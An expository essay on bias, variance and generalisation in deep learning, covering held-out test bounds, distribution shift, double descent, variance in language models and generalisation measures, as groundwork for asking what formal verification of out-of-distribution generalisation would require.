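# Bias, variance and generalisation in deep learning: what formal verification of out-of-distribution generalisation would require

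## What does it mean to say that a network generalises?

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, arranged in layers. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with its correct answer, such as the label "cat". A training algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step until the network's outputs mostly match these answers. The network generalises if it also does well on inputs outside the training examples. People train networks to do this, since they already have the answers to the training examples.

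Success on the training examples is poor evidence of generalisation. A program that stores every training image and looks up its label makes no training errors, but it can only guess the label of a new image. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses such programs to make this point. Practitioners therefore hold some examples back from training and score the finished network on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

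A held-out score measures how well a network does on one set of examples, but people often take it as evidence that the network will do as well next year or in another hospital. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise statement of what it must do. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is success on data from a different source than the training data. Whether formal verification can prove OOD generalisation depends a good deal on what "generalises" means, because the word covers at least four different claims.

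### Risk, and what one can measure of it

A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number, larger for worse predictions. For classification the usual choice is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so that the average loss is simply the error rate. Theory treats the source of the training examples as a probability distribution P, the training distribution, over pairs of an input x and a correct answer y. The risk of a fixed network f is its expected loss on a random pair from P:

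R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P.

Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* points out, nobody knows the precise form of P. The empirical risk is the same average over a finite sample S of n examples:

R_S(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

On the training set this is the training error, and on a held-out set it is the test error. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error. With ten equally common classes, the memoriser has a training error of 0 and a risk of about 90%, so its gap is about 90 points. A small gap alone does not make a network useful, since a network that answers "cat" to everything has almost no gap. Users care about the risk, and the gap matters because it helps to estimate it.

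Most results that connect the two assume independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sampling, which means that every example comes from the same distribution P and that knowing some examples gives no information about the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and adds that all his results depend on it. In his running example, predicting rain, the assumption holds only approximately because consecutive days resemble each other, and it holds better for days far apart.

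### When the data change

In deployment, inputs and their correct answers come from a distribution Q, and the risk that matters is R_Q(f). If Q equals P, the two risks are the same. If not, it helps to know what has changed. A distribution over pairs can be factored in two ways. P(x)·P(y|x) describes which inputs occur and then which answer goes with each, while P(y)·P(x|y) describes which answers occur and then what their inputs look like. Each standard kind of shift changes one of these factors, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an everyday example of each kind.

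Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be applied to cartoons, where a cartoon cat is still a cat. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but P(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common among patients but produces the same symptoms. Under concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. The same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so a label that is correct in one region can be wrong in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates concept shift the hardest of the three for any learning method, because the change happens outside anything the learning procedure can access.

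Real changes need not fit one of these headings, and the taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) has a fourth entry, "other shift", for the rest. Covariate shift also poses a problem when deployment brings inputs that P never produces, because P does not determine P(y|x) for them. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a dataset for predicting coffee quality contains no cheap coffee, so no method can learn the quality of cheap coffee from it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when such inputs occur. So the claim that cartoons are "only" a covariate shift from photographs rests on what people know about cats, and no number of photographs could confirm it.

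### Four claims under one name

The table sets out the claims that people run together when they say that a network generalises. The figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Example | What it quantifies over |
|---|---|---|
| A measured test score | The network got 200 of these 10,000 images wrong | The examples in the sample and nothing else |
| A bound on risk under P | With 95% confidence, R_P(f) is at most 3.2% | The average over everything P can produce; the 95% refers to random draws of the sample |
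| A bound for a set of distributions | R_Q(f) is at most 5% for every Q in a stated set | Every distribution in the set, the worst included; within each one, still an average |
| A proof about a region of inputs | For every image within a stated distance of this one, the output is "cat" | Every single input in the region, with no averaging |

The 95% in the second row means that, over repeated draws of a test sample, the procedure produces a true limit at least 95% of the time. The limit computed from any one sample is either true or false. It is also a limit on an average over P, so a network with a risk of 2% can fail every time on a kind of input that makes up 1% of P. A user who meets mostly that kind of input will see the network fail most of the time.

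The meaning of the third claim depends almost entirely on the stated set. If the set contains only P, the third claim is the same as the second. A common approach, which *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) follows, is to bound the error on Q by the error on P plus some measure of the distance between P and Q. The stated set is then all the distributions within a given distance of P.

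Neural network verifiers, programs that analyse a network's arithmetic directly, produce claims of the fourth kind. Such a proof concerns only the network's outputs, so we must separately assume that "cat" is the right answer throughout the region. Given that assumption, the network makes no errors under any Q that stays inside the region, so the fourth claim yields a fairly strong instance of the third. However, inputs in deployment may fall outside the region. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the related point that the disturbances covered by robustness guarantees need not match the way data shift naturally.

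The second and fourth claims can look alike. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) draws a boundary around a reachable set, the set of states that a moving system can get to. It then samples new scenarios, counts how many cross the boundary, and converts the count into an upper limit on the probability of a crossing. The result includes a geometric region, but it is a claim of the second kind, because some scenario may well cross the boundary. The limit means only that such scenarios are rare under the distribution that generated the test.

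### The held-out test, worked through

The simplest guarantee about risk comes from a held-out test set of n examples, drawn independently from P after the network is fixed. The network misclassifies each example with probability R_P(f), so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. If it makes 200 errors on 10,000 examples, the observed error rate is 2%. How much higher could the risk be?

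Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a quick answer. Write Δ for R_P(f) − R_S(f), the amount by which the test score understates the risk. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives the limit from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a. Applied to exp(λΔ) for any positive λ, it gives

Pr(Δ ≥ t) ≤ E[exp(λΔ)] · exp(−λt).

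For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The choice λ = 4nt makes the product smallest and leaves Pr(Δ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for t gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_P(f) ≤ R_S(f) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. With n = 10,000, the added term is √(3.0/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the upper limit on the risk is 3.2%. The added term shrinks slowly as n grows. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 15,000 examples, and halving it from there takes four times as many.

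The exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound from the same data and assumptions. It finds the largest error rate p at which the probability of 200 errors or fewer is still at least 5%, which is about 2.25%. The margin is therefore about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's is wider because it uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1, and so allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. At an error rate of 2%, the variance of a single loss is about a thirteenth of that. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact limit whenever the loss takes only the values 0 and 1, and there is little reason to do otherwise now that the computation is trivial. Hoeffding's formula remains useful for losses that take other values and for rough work by hand.

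The gap between the two methods is widest when the test turns up no errors at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this chance falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Ten thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.03%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality only puts it below 1.2%. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests for whether a system understands a subject, gives an example where the goal is to show that ridiculous answers have a probability below 0.00052. A test based on the Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's that adapts to small error rates, needs fewer than 10,000 samples. Hoeffding's formula would require about 5.5 million,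 even if none of the answers were ridiculous.

A common shortcut is even worse, because it can understate the true error. Many people report the observed error plus or minus two standard deviations, as though the errors followed a bell curve. When there are no errors in the test, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%. Langford objects that no finite test can justify that certainty.

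By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

### What the calculation takes for granted

This arithmetic applies however the network works and however many parameters it has, which is a great strength. But it does depend on three facts about the test.

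The test examples must play no part in choosing the network. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why using "bad" datasets, which are samples on which a network's error rate is far from its risk. Any fixed network has some bad datasets, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that they are rare. But a trained network depends on its training set, and the inequality does not rule out that every training set is bad for the network it produces, as happens with the memoriser. Bounds computed from the training set need another way to deal with this possibility.

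The same problem arises in a milder form when people reuse a test set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about jelly beans and acne, in which testing enough colours eventually produces a "significant" link. If a team fixes 20 networks in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples, it can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/20. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 1.2 percentage points to 1.7, which is tolerable. But teams usually look at the first network's score before designing the second, so information about the test set leaks into the design, and the simple correction for 20 networks no longer suffices. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) devised a method for safely reusing a held-out set under these conditions, though using a new test set is simpler.

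The examples must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 test images are frames from 100 video clips, and the network gets either every frame of a clip right or every frame wrong. Then 200 errors amount to two failures in 100 trials, and the exact upper limit is about 6.2% instead of 2.25%. Cross-validation, which divides the data into folds and tests on each fold a network trained on the rest, has a related weakness. The training sets overlap, so the results are not independent, and Gorriz shows that adding folds need not add evidence when the dependence is strong.

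Finally, deployment must draw from the same distribution as the test, which is the hardest of the three conditions to check. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of a well-known benchmark of small labelled photographs, notes that it is often hard to argue that a new test set comes from exactly the original distribution, because usually nobody has defined that distribution precisely. A test set can also share the faults of the training set. The textbook chapter on distribution shift describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company compared samples from patients with samples from healthy university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. If the company had held back a random part of these samples for testing, the score would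 have been excellent and the binomial limit on R_P(f) valid, but the patients of a real clinic would have come from a different distribution, Q. Drawing a conclusion about R_Q(f) requires either labelled examples from Q or a premise that relates Q to P.

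## What does the bias–variance decomposition say about error on new data?

A held-out test measures a network's error under P but doesn't show what causes it. The bias–variance decomposition splits the expected error into parts with different causes, and these parts can behave differently when the data change. It describes a training procedure rather than a single network. If we draw many training sets of the same size from P, train a network on each, and compare the networks' predictions for one new input, the average prediction may be wrong, and the individual predictions may also scatter around it. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) applied this distinction, already well known in statistics, to neural networks.

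### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a network predicts a number from an input x, with squared error as the loss. The same x can have different correct answers y. For example, two houses with identical descriptions may sell at different prices. For a fixed x, let m(x) = E[y|x] be the mean of these answers and σ²(x) their variance, and let f_S(x) be the prediction of the network trained on training set S.

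First, average over the new answer y and keep S fixed. The error y − f_S(x) is the sum of y − m(x) and m(x) − f_S(x). Squaring it gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because y − m(x) has mean zero and the new answer is independent of S. This leaves

E[(y − f_S(x))² | x, S] = σ²(x) + (f_S(x) − m(x))².

No network can remove the first term, the noise. Next, average over training sets. Write f̄(x) for the mean prediction, E_S[f_S(x)], and split f_S(x) − m(x) into f_S(x) − f̄(x) and f̄(x) − m(x). The first part averages to zero and the second does not depend on S, so the cross term vanishes again:

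expected squared error at x = σ²(x) + (f̄(x) − m(x))² + E_S[(f_S(x) − f̄(x))²].

The second term is the squared bias and the third is the variance. Suppose the correct answer is always 10, and half of all training sets lead to a prediction of 7 and the other half to 9. The mean prediction is 8, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1. The squared errors are 9 and 1, and their average is 5, the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

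Geman and colleagues illustrate bias and variance with two extreme learning procedures. One reproduces every noisy training answer exactly, so it has no bias at the training inputs, but its variance there equals the noise variance. The other ignores the data and always outputs the same function, so it has no variance but probably a large bias.

### Why classification has several versions

The derivation fails for the 0/1 loss, which has no square to expand. The usual substitute treats the networks' most common answer as the "average" prediction. The bias at x is then 0 if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the share of networks that give a different answer. Suppose there are two classes and 60% of the networks get an image right. The bias is 0, and the variance and error rate are both 0.4. If 60% get it wrong, the bias is 1 and the variance is still 0.4, but the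 error rate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Variance adds to the error in the first case and reduces it in the second. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that one therefore cannot average bias and variance separately over a dataset and add the results to get the error rate.

Two other losses avoid this problem by scoring the probabilities a network assigns to the classes. The Brier score is the squared distance between these probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. It splits exactly as squared error does. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, also splits into two terms, but its average prediction is a rescaled geometric mean of the networks' probabilities. If two networks give the right one of two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the average prediction is 0.745 under the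 Brier score and about 0.909 under cross-entropy. The same networks therefore have different biases under the two losses, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either loss.

### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

The decomposition by itself does not imply a trade-off between bias and variance. Geman and colleagues added one as an empirical claim: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." A small network can represent few functions and will probably miss the right one, while a large network can fit chance patterns in its training set. As the network grows, test error should therefore fall and then rise, in a U shape. Textbooks advised choosing the network size with the lowest test error.

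Practitioners ignored this advice with great success. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that test error can fall again as models grow. They used random feature models, which are two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. With 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the test error followed the U up to a peak at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training set perfectly. At the peak, the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, a pattern they named double descent. Fully trained two-layer networks behaved similarly. With 4,000 images and ten classes, their threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

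Their explanation is that a larger model contains more functions that fit the data perfectly, and some of these are smoother. To illustrate this, they fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The size of the coefficients, measured by a scaled norm, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked much smoother.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in modern networks. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing 15% of the training labels with wrong ones, and the test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit the training set. Without the wrong labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 shrank to a plateau, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. The test error of a large network could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.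 Some translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, because the larger training set moved the size at which a model can just fit the data closer to theirs.

Ordinary least squares shows where such a peak can come from. Suppose the p features are independent standard normal variables, the answers are a linear function of them plus noise of variance 1, and there are n training examples. If p is less than n − 1, the variance averaged over new inputs is p/(n − p − 1). With 1,000 examples it is about 0.010 for 10 features, 9.1 for 900 and 110 for 990. When p is close to n, the data hardly constrain some combinations of coefficients, so a little noise in the answers changes the coefficients a lot. If p is greater than n + 1, many solutions fit the training data perfectly. The one with the smallest coefficients has variance n/(p − n − 1), which falls to about 1.0 at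 2,000 features.

The same formula also explains how extra data can increase error on new data. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect. With 1,000 features, going from 500 examples to 990 raises the variance from 1.0 to 110. The bias falls, but the total error still rises unless the signal is about 200 times as strong as the noise.

### Which source of variance makes the peak

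The initial parameters of a network are also random, and for a while researchers disagreed about which source of randomness was responsible. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) reports that both bias and variance fall as networks get wider. In its experiments, the variance due to sampling levelled off once the network was large enough, while the variance due to optimisation kept falling. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls. The total error then shows a double descent only if the hump in the variance outweighs the falling bias, and wrong labels make the hump larger. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) attributes the peak to label noise and initialisation, and explains that an earlier analysis had found a peak in the bias only because it counted initialisation variance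 as part of the bias.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trace much of this disagreement to bookkeeping. One can first remove the variance that the training data explain and attribute the rest to initialisation, or do it the other way round, and the peak always ends up in the remainder. They define three terms instead:

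- V_D is the variance across training sets after averaging predictions over initialisations.
- V_P is the variance across initialisations after averaging predictions over training sets.
- V_PD is the total variance minus V_D and V_P.

For random feature models in the limit of large dimensions, Adlam and Pennington calculated that the peak occurs in the interaction term V_PD, while the bias falls steadily with width and stays finite at the threshold. Label noise worsens the peak but is not necessary for it. Averaging the predictions of many networks with different initialisations removes V_P and V_PD, and therefore the peak. They also note that Geman and colleagues had seen the variance of simple networks eventually fall with width, but had dismissed it as a quirk of optimisation.

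### Was the classical account wrong?

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* presents its results as evidence against the claim that low bias comes with high variance, though it accepts the claim for several older methods. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reply in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the horizontal axis of the double descent plots is misleading. They re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, the number of parameters grows first because a single tree gets more leaves and then, once that tree can grow no further, because the model averages more trees. The error follows a conventional curve as leaves are added and another as trees are added, and the second descent starts where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by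 switching earlier.

The switch is harder to see in linear regression. Past the threshold, the smallest-coefficient solution is equivalent to a regression on only n directions, which are derived from the inputs without using the answers. Adding features improves these directions but does not increase the number of fitted parameters.

Curth and colleagues then propose a better horizontal axis, the effective number of parameters. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training answers, f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + s_n(x)y_n. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. When this number is computed on the test inputs and used as the axis, the double descent curves become U-shaped.

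This is a clarification, but it proves less than it may seem to. If the noise variance is σ² and the weights are fixed, the variance of the prediction at x is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The new axis is therefore the variance itself in different units, so the models past the peak unsurprisingly turn out to be less complex. The analysis also deliberately excludes deep networks. Others doubt that double descent was ever so mysterious. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) observes that researchers described it about three decades before its modern revival and that it occurs in linear models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because ordinary precautions such as early stopping suppress it.

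The decomposition still holds, since it is an identity, but the rule that variance increases with the number of parameters beyond some point does not. Anyone who wants to use variance in a safety argument therefore has to measure it.

### The same identity under a different distribution

The derivation holds x fixed and never assumes that x comes from P, so we can train on samples from P and average the three terms over inputs from Q. Under covariate shift, the function m stays the same and only the weight given to each input changes. Bias and variance can respond very differently to this change, as two small examples show.

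An example of the first is least squares with 10 uncorrelated features of mean 0 and variance 1, 1,000 training examples, noise of variance 1 and a true relation that is linear. There is no bias under any Q. The variance at an input x is approximately the sum of its squared features divided by n. Under P that sum averages 10, so the average variance is about 0.010. If one feature has 100 times the variance at deployment, the sum averages 9 + 100 = 109 and the average variance rises to about 0.109. By the measure of Curth and colleagues, the 10-parameter model uses about 109 effective parameters on the new inputs. Increasing the training set to about 10,900 examples from P would bring the average variance back to 0.010.

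The second example is a straight line fitted to y = x², without noise, using inputs spread evenly over [0, 1]. With plenty of data, the fitted line is x − 1/6, and its mean squared error under P is 1/180, or about 0.0056. At x = 3 the line gives 2.83 and the correct value is 9, so the squared error is about 38, nearly 7,000 times as large. More data from P does not help, because it only brings the fitted line closer to x − 1/6. The table shows both examples, each with 1,000 training points.

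| Example | Squared bias under P | Variance under P | Squared bias at deployment | Variance at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, one feature with 100 times the variance | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.109 |
| Straight line fitted to x², used at x = 3 | 0.0056 | 0.00001 | 38 | 0.0007 |

At x = 3 the variance is 0.0007, so lines fitted to different samples of 1,000 points give predictions within a few hundredths of each other. Someone who checked the model by retraining it would see nearly identical predictions, all wrong by more than 6.

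Geman and colleagues argued that hard perceptual tasks require extrapolation, and that methods without built-in assumptions give essentially unpredictable results on such tasks. They concluded that designers must build in the right biases.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

The variance term depends only on predictions, so one can estimate it under Q without labels. One way is to train two networks on independent training sets from P, run both on inputs from Q, and take half the average squared difference between their predictions. The expected value of this estimate equals the variance under Q. In practice, people often have only one training set and change the random initialisation instead, so their estimate includes V_P and V_PD but not V_D. Splitting the data in half gives independent training sets, but the estimate is then for networks trained on half as many examples.

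The bias term contains m(x), which no amount of retraining can reveal. In a hypothetical second world, the correct answer is x² up to x = 1 and then bends to reach 2.83 at x = 3. The training data, unlabelled inputs and fitted lines have the same distributions in both worlds. The squared bias at x = 3 is 38 in the first world and 0 in the second, so no procedure that uses only these data can estimate it correctly in both. Methods that use disagreement between networks to certify accuracy therefore need a further assumption.

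The problem is much smaller when labels from Q are available. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* measures bias and variance on CIFAR10-C, a set of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which is possible because a blurred photograph of a frog keeps the label "frog". When each input has only one label, subtracting variance from squared error does not separate noise from squared bias, but it does give an estimate of their sum, which retraining alone cannot provide.

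The three terms are averages over training sets, so even knowing all of them exactly would not bound the error of a particular deployed network. In the least-squares example, the excess error under Q (the error beyond the noise) averages 0.109, but it exceeds 0.39 for about one training set in twenty. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the excess error is at most 20 times its mean, or about 2.2, with probability at least 95% over training sets. Even that calculation requires the bias under Q, which we know is zero here only because we assumed that the true function is linear.

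### Larger models under covariate shift

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) calculates the exact error, bias and variance of random feature regression, in the limit of high dimension, when the inputs follow one multivariate normal distribution in training and another in deployment. It proves that, past the interpolation threshold, none of the three increases as the model gains parameters, although the formulas for least squares might suggest that models with a great many parameters are especially fragile when inputs change. The paper also ranks shifts by how much they affect performance, and shows that with infinitely many excess parameters the best strength of regularisation does not depend on the shift.

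The result agrees with earlier observations that larger networks tend to perform better on shifted data. But it compares models under the same shift, and an error that does not increase with size can still be large at every size. Normal distributions of this kind also cover the whole input space, so training inputs can in principle occur anywhere that deployment inputs do, unlike in the straight-line example, which had no training inputs beyond x = 1.

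### Bias and variance in language models

Hägele and colleagues adapt the decomposition to study how language models fail, in a way that partly answers the objection about single networks. They keep the model fixed and average over its randomly sampled outputs and, for multiple-choice questions, over random choices of worked examples in the prompt. Bias is then the error in that model's average answer. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its errors are all inconsistent.

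The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. Each multiple-choice question on science (GPQA) or general knowledge (MMLU) was answered 30 times, three times with each of 10 sets of worked examples. Each model also attempted the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified 30 times, and its code was scored by which unit tests it passed.

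In all these settings, the variance share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions are also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, at similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the results for the hardest questions were quite scattered. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that minimises a function step by step. Among these models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and did not change the bias.

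Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critic writing as RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that variance's share of a model's error doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it is almost never wrong. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the type of error still matters, because a model whose errors are mostly variance will not pursue the same wrong goal every time. The team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated answers.

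The programming metric shows how much the objection matters. If a unit test passes in a fraction q of the runs, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). The variance share for that test is therefore q, the pass rate. If a model improves from passing 24 of 30 runs to passing 27, its "incoherence" rises from 0.8 to 0.9. This makes comparisons between models of different ability hard to interpret. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts is more reliable because the scores were similar, but the result has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models.

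All of these measurements need a correct answer for each question. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of safety questions and let the models respond freely, they had no correct answer to measure bias against. They converted the responses into numerical vectors and reported only the variance. A model that gave the same harmful response every time would score zero on that measure.

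## Why do measures that track generalisation fall short of a guarantee?

Estimating bias requires correct answers from outside the training set. Generalisation measures are meant to track a network's error on new data without such answers. They are numbers computed from the network or its training run, and researchers have proposed dozens of them. Many come from generalisation bounds, which are theorems that put an upper limit on the risk.

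### Networks that fit random labels

The oldest measures describe the class of all functions that a network could represent. Training picks one member of this class after looking at the training set, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which limits the gap for every member at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets S,

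|R_P(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ ε for every function h in the class.

Whichever function training picks, its risk is then within ε of its training error. The size of ε depends on how varied the functions in the class are, and the standard measure of this variety for binary classification is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number d for which functions in the class can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways. For example, rules of the form "positive above this threshold" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot make the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative. If d is small compared with the number of examples n, ε is small.

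Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that this approach fails for deep networks. They trained a small, 1.65-million-parameter version of the Inception image classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the network again with the same settings. They did the same with a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

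| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples is the same for true and random labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must allow for a gap of that size. The network trained on true labels had a gap of about 14 points. For that network, the bound is vacuous because it guarantees only an error of at most about 90%, which random guessing also achieves.

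Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of k numbers each. Their construction reduces each input to a single number, sorts the inputs by it, and sets the threshold of one hidden unit just below each number. The first input then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so each output weight can be chosen in turn to give the next input its assigned label. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as their Inception network had.

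*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment counts against the idea that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class, because a simple effective class could not have fitted the random labels. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, does not explain the results either. Without the two regularisation techniques that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. The same training procedure can evidently produce both a network that generalises and one that has memorised noise. A useful measure must distinguish between them, so it must depend on the trained weights or the data.

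### Norms, margins and sharpness

Norm measures use the size of the weights or how far they have moved. If W_i is the matrix of weights in layer i after training and W_i⁰ the same matrix before training, the distance from initialisation is

√(Σ_i ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The hope is that memorising arbitrary labels takes larger weights than learning a real pattern.

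Margin measures use how clearly the network prefers the right answer. If f_j(x) is the network's score for class j, the margin of an example (x, y) is

γ(x, y) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x).

The margin γ of a whole network is commonly defined as the 10th percentile of its margins on the training set. A large margin is supposed to indicate good generalisation, so the measure is 1/γ. Many bounds divide a norm by the margin, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without changing any prediction.

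Sharpness measures are based on how much random noise the weights tolerate. One version is 1/σ², where σ is the largest standard deviation of independent normal noise that can be added to every weight while the average training error stays below 5%. These measures are related to PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomised networks and are explained in the next section.

A measure can appear in a valid bound without causing good generalisation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. One bound on its risk is proportional to the norm of its weight vector. Doubling the weight vector after training doubles the bound but does not move the boundary, so the risk stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found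 a similar mismatch in a linear model of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

All three families of measures depend only on the network and its training set. Their values are the same whether the network later classifies photographs or cartoons, so they can track at most the risk under P.

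### Do the measures rank networks correctly?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The networks differed in seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). Each network trained until its loss reached a fixed threshold, so that differences in training error would not distort the comparison.

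Jiang and colleagues' basic score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. But a measure can score well for the wrong reason. In their experiments, a measure that detected a network's depth and was otherwise random would have τ = 0.362, ordering about 68% of pairs correctly. They therefore also used a stricter score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over all seven settings. The depth detector scores only 0.11 on this.

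Sharpness measures tracked generalisation best overall. Many norm measures did worse than chance when training involved a lot of randomness. One well-known bound contains the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. This bound correlated strongly and negatively with the generalisation gap, so it tended to be larger for networks that generalised better.

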